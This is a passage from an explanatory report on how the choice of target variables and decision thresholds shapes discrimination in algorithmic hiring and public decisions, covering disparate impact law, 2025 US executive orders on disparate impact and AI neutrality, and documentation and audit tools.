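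In this invented example, a company wants to hire 100 salespeople from 200 men and 200 women. Its model predicts which applicants would have high total sales. A plaintiff proposes a model that predicts sales per hour worked, which does not penalise part-time staff.

| | Company's model | Plaintiff's model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions of high total sales | 80% | 72% |
| Correct predictions of high hourly sales | 71% | 80% |
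| Men selected | 32% | 26% |
| Women selected | 18% | 24% |

If the court measures performance by total sales, the plaintiff's model is 8 percentage points less accurate and may not qualify as an alternative. If it uses hourly sales, the plaintiff's model is both more accurate and less discriminatory. *The Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff Myth in AI* (Cofone, 2025), a draft paper, argues more generally that accuracy is always relative to a chosen output. The plaintiff therefore has to persuade the court that the company needs productive salespeople and that total sales are a poor measure of productivity.

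Courts also disagree about how good an alternative has to be. Black et al. report that some require it to be "equally effective" and others only "comparably effective", and that some count its cost against it. The plaintiff usually has to prove that the alternative exists and would reduce the disparity. This is a serious obstacle to proposing a new target, because the company may never have recorded the hours its staff worked. King and Wang (2023) say in *Artificial Intelligence as a Less Discriminatory Alternative* that courts have refused alternatives that plaintiffs proposed but approved some that employers adopted voluntarily.

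Courts have good reason to be careful about proposed alternatives. Laufer and colleagues prove that if no two applicants are identical, someone can always write a rule that is perfectly accurate on one set of applicants and has no disparity on another. For example, the rule could pick exactly the successful people in the company's old data and everyone in its new data. Such a rule would be useless for hiring, so a court also has to judge whether an alternative is reasonable and likely to work on future applicants. A plaintiff who can also choose the target has even more ways to find a model that looks good in hindsight.

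*Less Discriminatory Algorithms* argues that developers who search for a fairer model will very probably find one. In one study it cites, researchers found models with accuracy within 1% of the original's and a racial disparity in selection rates more than 10% lower. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) proposes requiring businesses to make reasonable efforts to search. Even then, businesses might look only at minor variations; the investigators at Upstart, for example, varied only the features. Black and colleagues note that the law does not specify exactly how much performance a fairer model may lose.

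### What the April 2025 order changed

On 23 April 2025, President Trump signed the executive order *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*. It told federal agencies to give disparate impact enforcement low priority and started the process of removing the doctrine from some of their regulations. The order argues that the doctrine almost presumes discrimination wherever outcomes differ, and so pushes businesses to balance their workforces by race to avoid lawsuits.

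This worry is fair for employers who act out of caution, but it exaggerates what happens in court. A company can defend a disparity there by showing a business need, and plaintiffs have struggled to persuade courts to accept their alternatives. *When Machines Discriminate* (2026), a report from civil rights advocates, replies that the doctrine gives AI developers a reason to test their systems for discriminatory results and fix them.

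An executive order cannot repeal a statute. Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991, and the Supreme Court confirmed in 2015 that it applies to housing, so individuals can still sue in both areas. Many state laws recognise the doctrine too. In May 2025, a federal judge in California let older job applicants bring a collective claim that screening tools from the software company Workday had disadvantaged them.

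The order has more effect where people depend on agencies to enforce the rules. Since 2001, individuals have not been able to sue under the federal regulations against disparate racial impact in federally funded programmes, and the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its version of those regulations in December 2025. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau moved to drop disparate impact from its lending rules. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission decided to close its pending disparate impact complaints by the end of September 2025. A rejected job applicant can still go to court, but she may have to pay for experts to examine the employer's model if no agency investigates.

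### A government defines neutrality

Three months after the disparate impact order, the administration set a disputed definition of its own in another executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (23 July 2025). The order lays down two principles for the language models that federal agencies buy. Under the first, "truth-seeking", models should be accurate, objective and open about uncertainty. Under the second, "ideological neutrality", they should not favour "ideological dogmas such as DEI". Developers must not intentionally build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. In December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies to put both principles into their contracts and to collect documentation from vendors.

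The government's main reason for the order is that ideology had made some models inaccurate. The order describes an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes, America's founders and Vikings. It says the government should be hesitant to regulate private AI models but has an obligation not to buy ones that sacrifice accuracy to an agenda. The argument is strong in the case of the popes, because an official who asks for a picture of a historical figure needs it to be accurate, and people of any politics can check whether it is.

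Neutrality is harder to check. Suppose an official asks a model whether the police treat Black drivers unfairly. An answer might count as neutral if it gives both sides equal space, if it declines to reach a conclusion, or if it reports the best research even when that favours one side. Giving both sides equal space could violate the truth-seeking principle if the evidence is lopsided. But an answer that follows the research could look like dogma, because the order lists systemic racism and unconscious bias as objectionable DEI concepts. Two officials could judge the same answer differently, and the order provides no test for deciding which of them is right.

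Critics object that the order is not neutral, because it names DEI as its example of dogma. Senator Edward Markey, a Democrat, wrote to leading AI companies that the order gave them a financial incentive to avoid output that would upset the administration. If a company sells the same model to everyone, this would affect ordinary users too. The judge in the humanities-grants case also treated DEI as a viewpoint, but the government probably has more freedom to choose tools for its own staff than to cancel grants for other people's work.

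The order tells the budget office to avoid being too prescriptive, and it lets vendors meet the requirement about hidden judgments by disclosing things like the model's standing instructions or test results. Disclosure is probably the most useful part, because an agency can see what a developer chose even if the two disagree about what is neutral. The ban on intentional judgments is less helpful, because a model can pick up a slant from its training text without anyone intending it, and a developer who wants to remove the slant has to decide deliberately what the right balance is.

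### Comparing definitions before choosing one

To assess a definition, an auditor needs to know what else the institution could have chosen. A useful record would state the aim in ordinary words, the target variable, the alternatives the team considered and why it rejected them. In their 2023 survey, Black and colleagues propose a template called a "pipeline card" for documenting choices at each stage of a project.

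They also found that people need help with this. In their study, 37 graduate students who had all taken a machine learning course heard a 45-minute lecture on how design choices cause harm, then had half an hour to analyse an example in teams. In a team working on organ transplants, some members said the model should predict who *should* receive an organ, while others said who *would*. Several teams blamed "biased data" without explaining how the data had caused the harm. This was one class with no comparison group, but the results suggest that general awareness of the problem is not enough.

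Software can make the comparison easier. *FairTargetSim* (Gala, Phillips-Brown and colleagues, 2024) presents a free simulator in which the user plays an employer and defines a "good" employee twice, each time using sliders to set how much memory, processing speed, reasoning, attention and self-restraint matter. The simulator applies these weights to real people's scores on cognitive tests.

The simulator labels 100 people from the top 15% as "good", trains a model on each definition, and breaks down each model's selections by gender, age, education and nationality. In one example, the median score of American candidates was about 0.57 under one definition and 0.63 under the other. Gala and colleagues report that different definitions often produce major differences in who is selected.

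The simulator draws the 100 "good" employees at random from the top group, so some of the difference between two models may be due to chance. A user could enter the same definition twice to see how much the results vary. The data also don't include anyone's job performance, so the simulator can show that the choice of definition matters but not which definition is better. Gala and colleagues suggest that employers adapt the simulator to their own records, for example by combining several managers' opinions of who is good or several measures of performance.

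### Logging changes

Settings need a similar record. A good change log entry gives the old and new settings, who asked for the change and why, whether there was new evidence, and how the change would have affected past cases. Suppose a city plans to lower its threshold from 0.56 to 0.50. It runs last year's 1,000 applications through both versions and finds that flags rise from 200 to 260, and that 45 of the 60 extra flags were for applicants without Dutch nationality. The official who approves the change would then know whom it affects. An honest entry for ICE's 2017 update would have given the executive order as the reason and listed no new evidence about risk.

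The AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. These logs will help investigators reconstruct what a system did, but they can't tell from scores and times why somebody moved a threshold. Deployers must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Researchers needed more than two years to get ICE's scoring rules, so six months could be far too short.

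If the log also lists the rejected settings, an outsider can check how unusual the chosen setting's results are, much as the m-value measures this for research findings.

### Is there evidence that this works?

There is very little direct evidence. Gala and colleagues leave for future studies the question of whether their simulator changes how people design hiring systems. Black and colleagues offer their pipeline card as a first version, and the AI Act's documentation duties are not yet in force. A simple experiment would give some teams a template for recording rejected targets, give others none, and have independent experts rate the targets each team chooses.

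Outside review can at least expose omissions. Inspectors found, for example, that the IRS had not decided how to measure progress on racial disparities in its audits. But a rule that depends on companies to report on themselves may accomplish little. Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use certain hiring software to publish a yearly audit comparing selection rates by race and sex. Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, checked 391 employers and found only 18 published audits. Employers largely decide whether the law covers their software, so the researchers could not tell how many of the rest were breaking it. The law also does not require the published audits to explain how the employer defined a good candidate.
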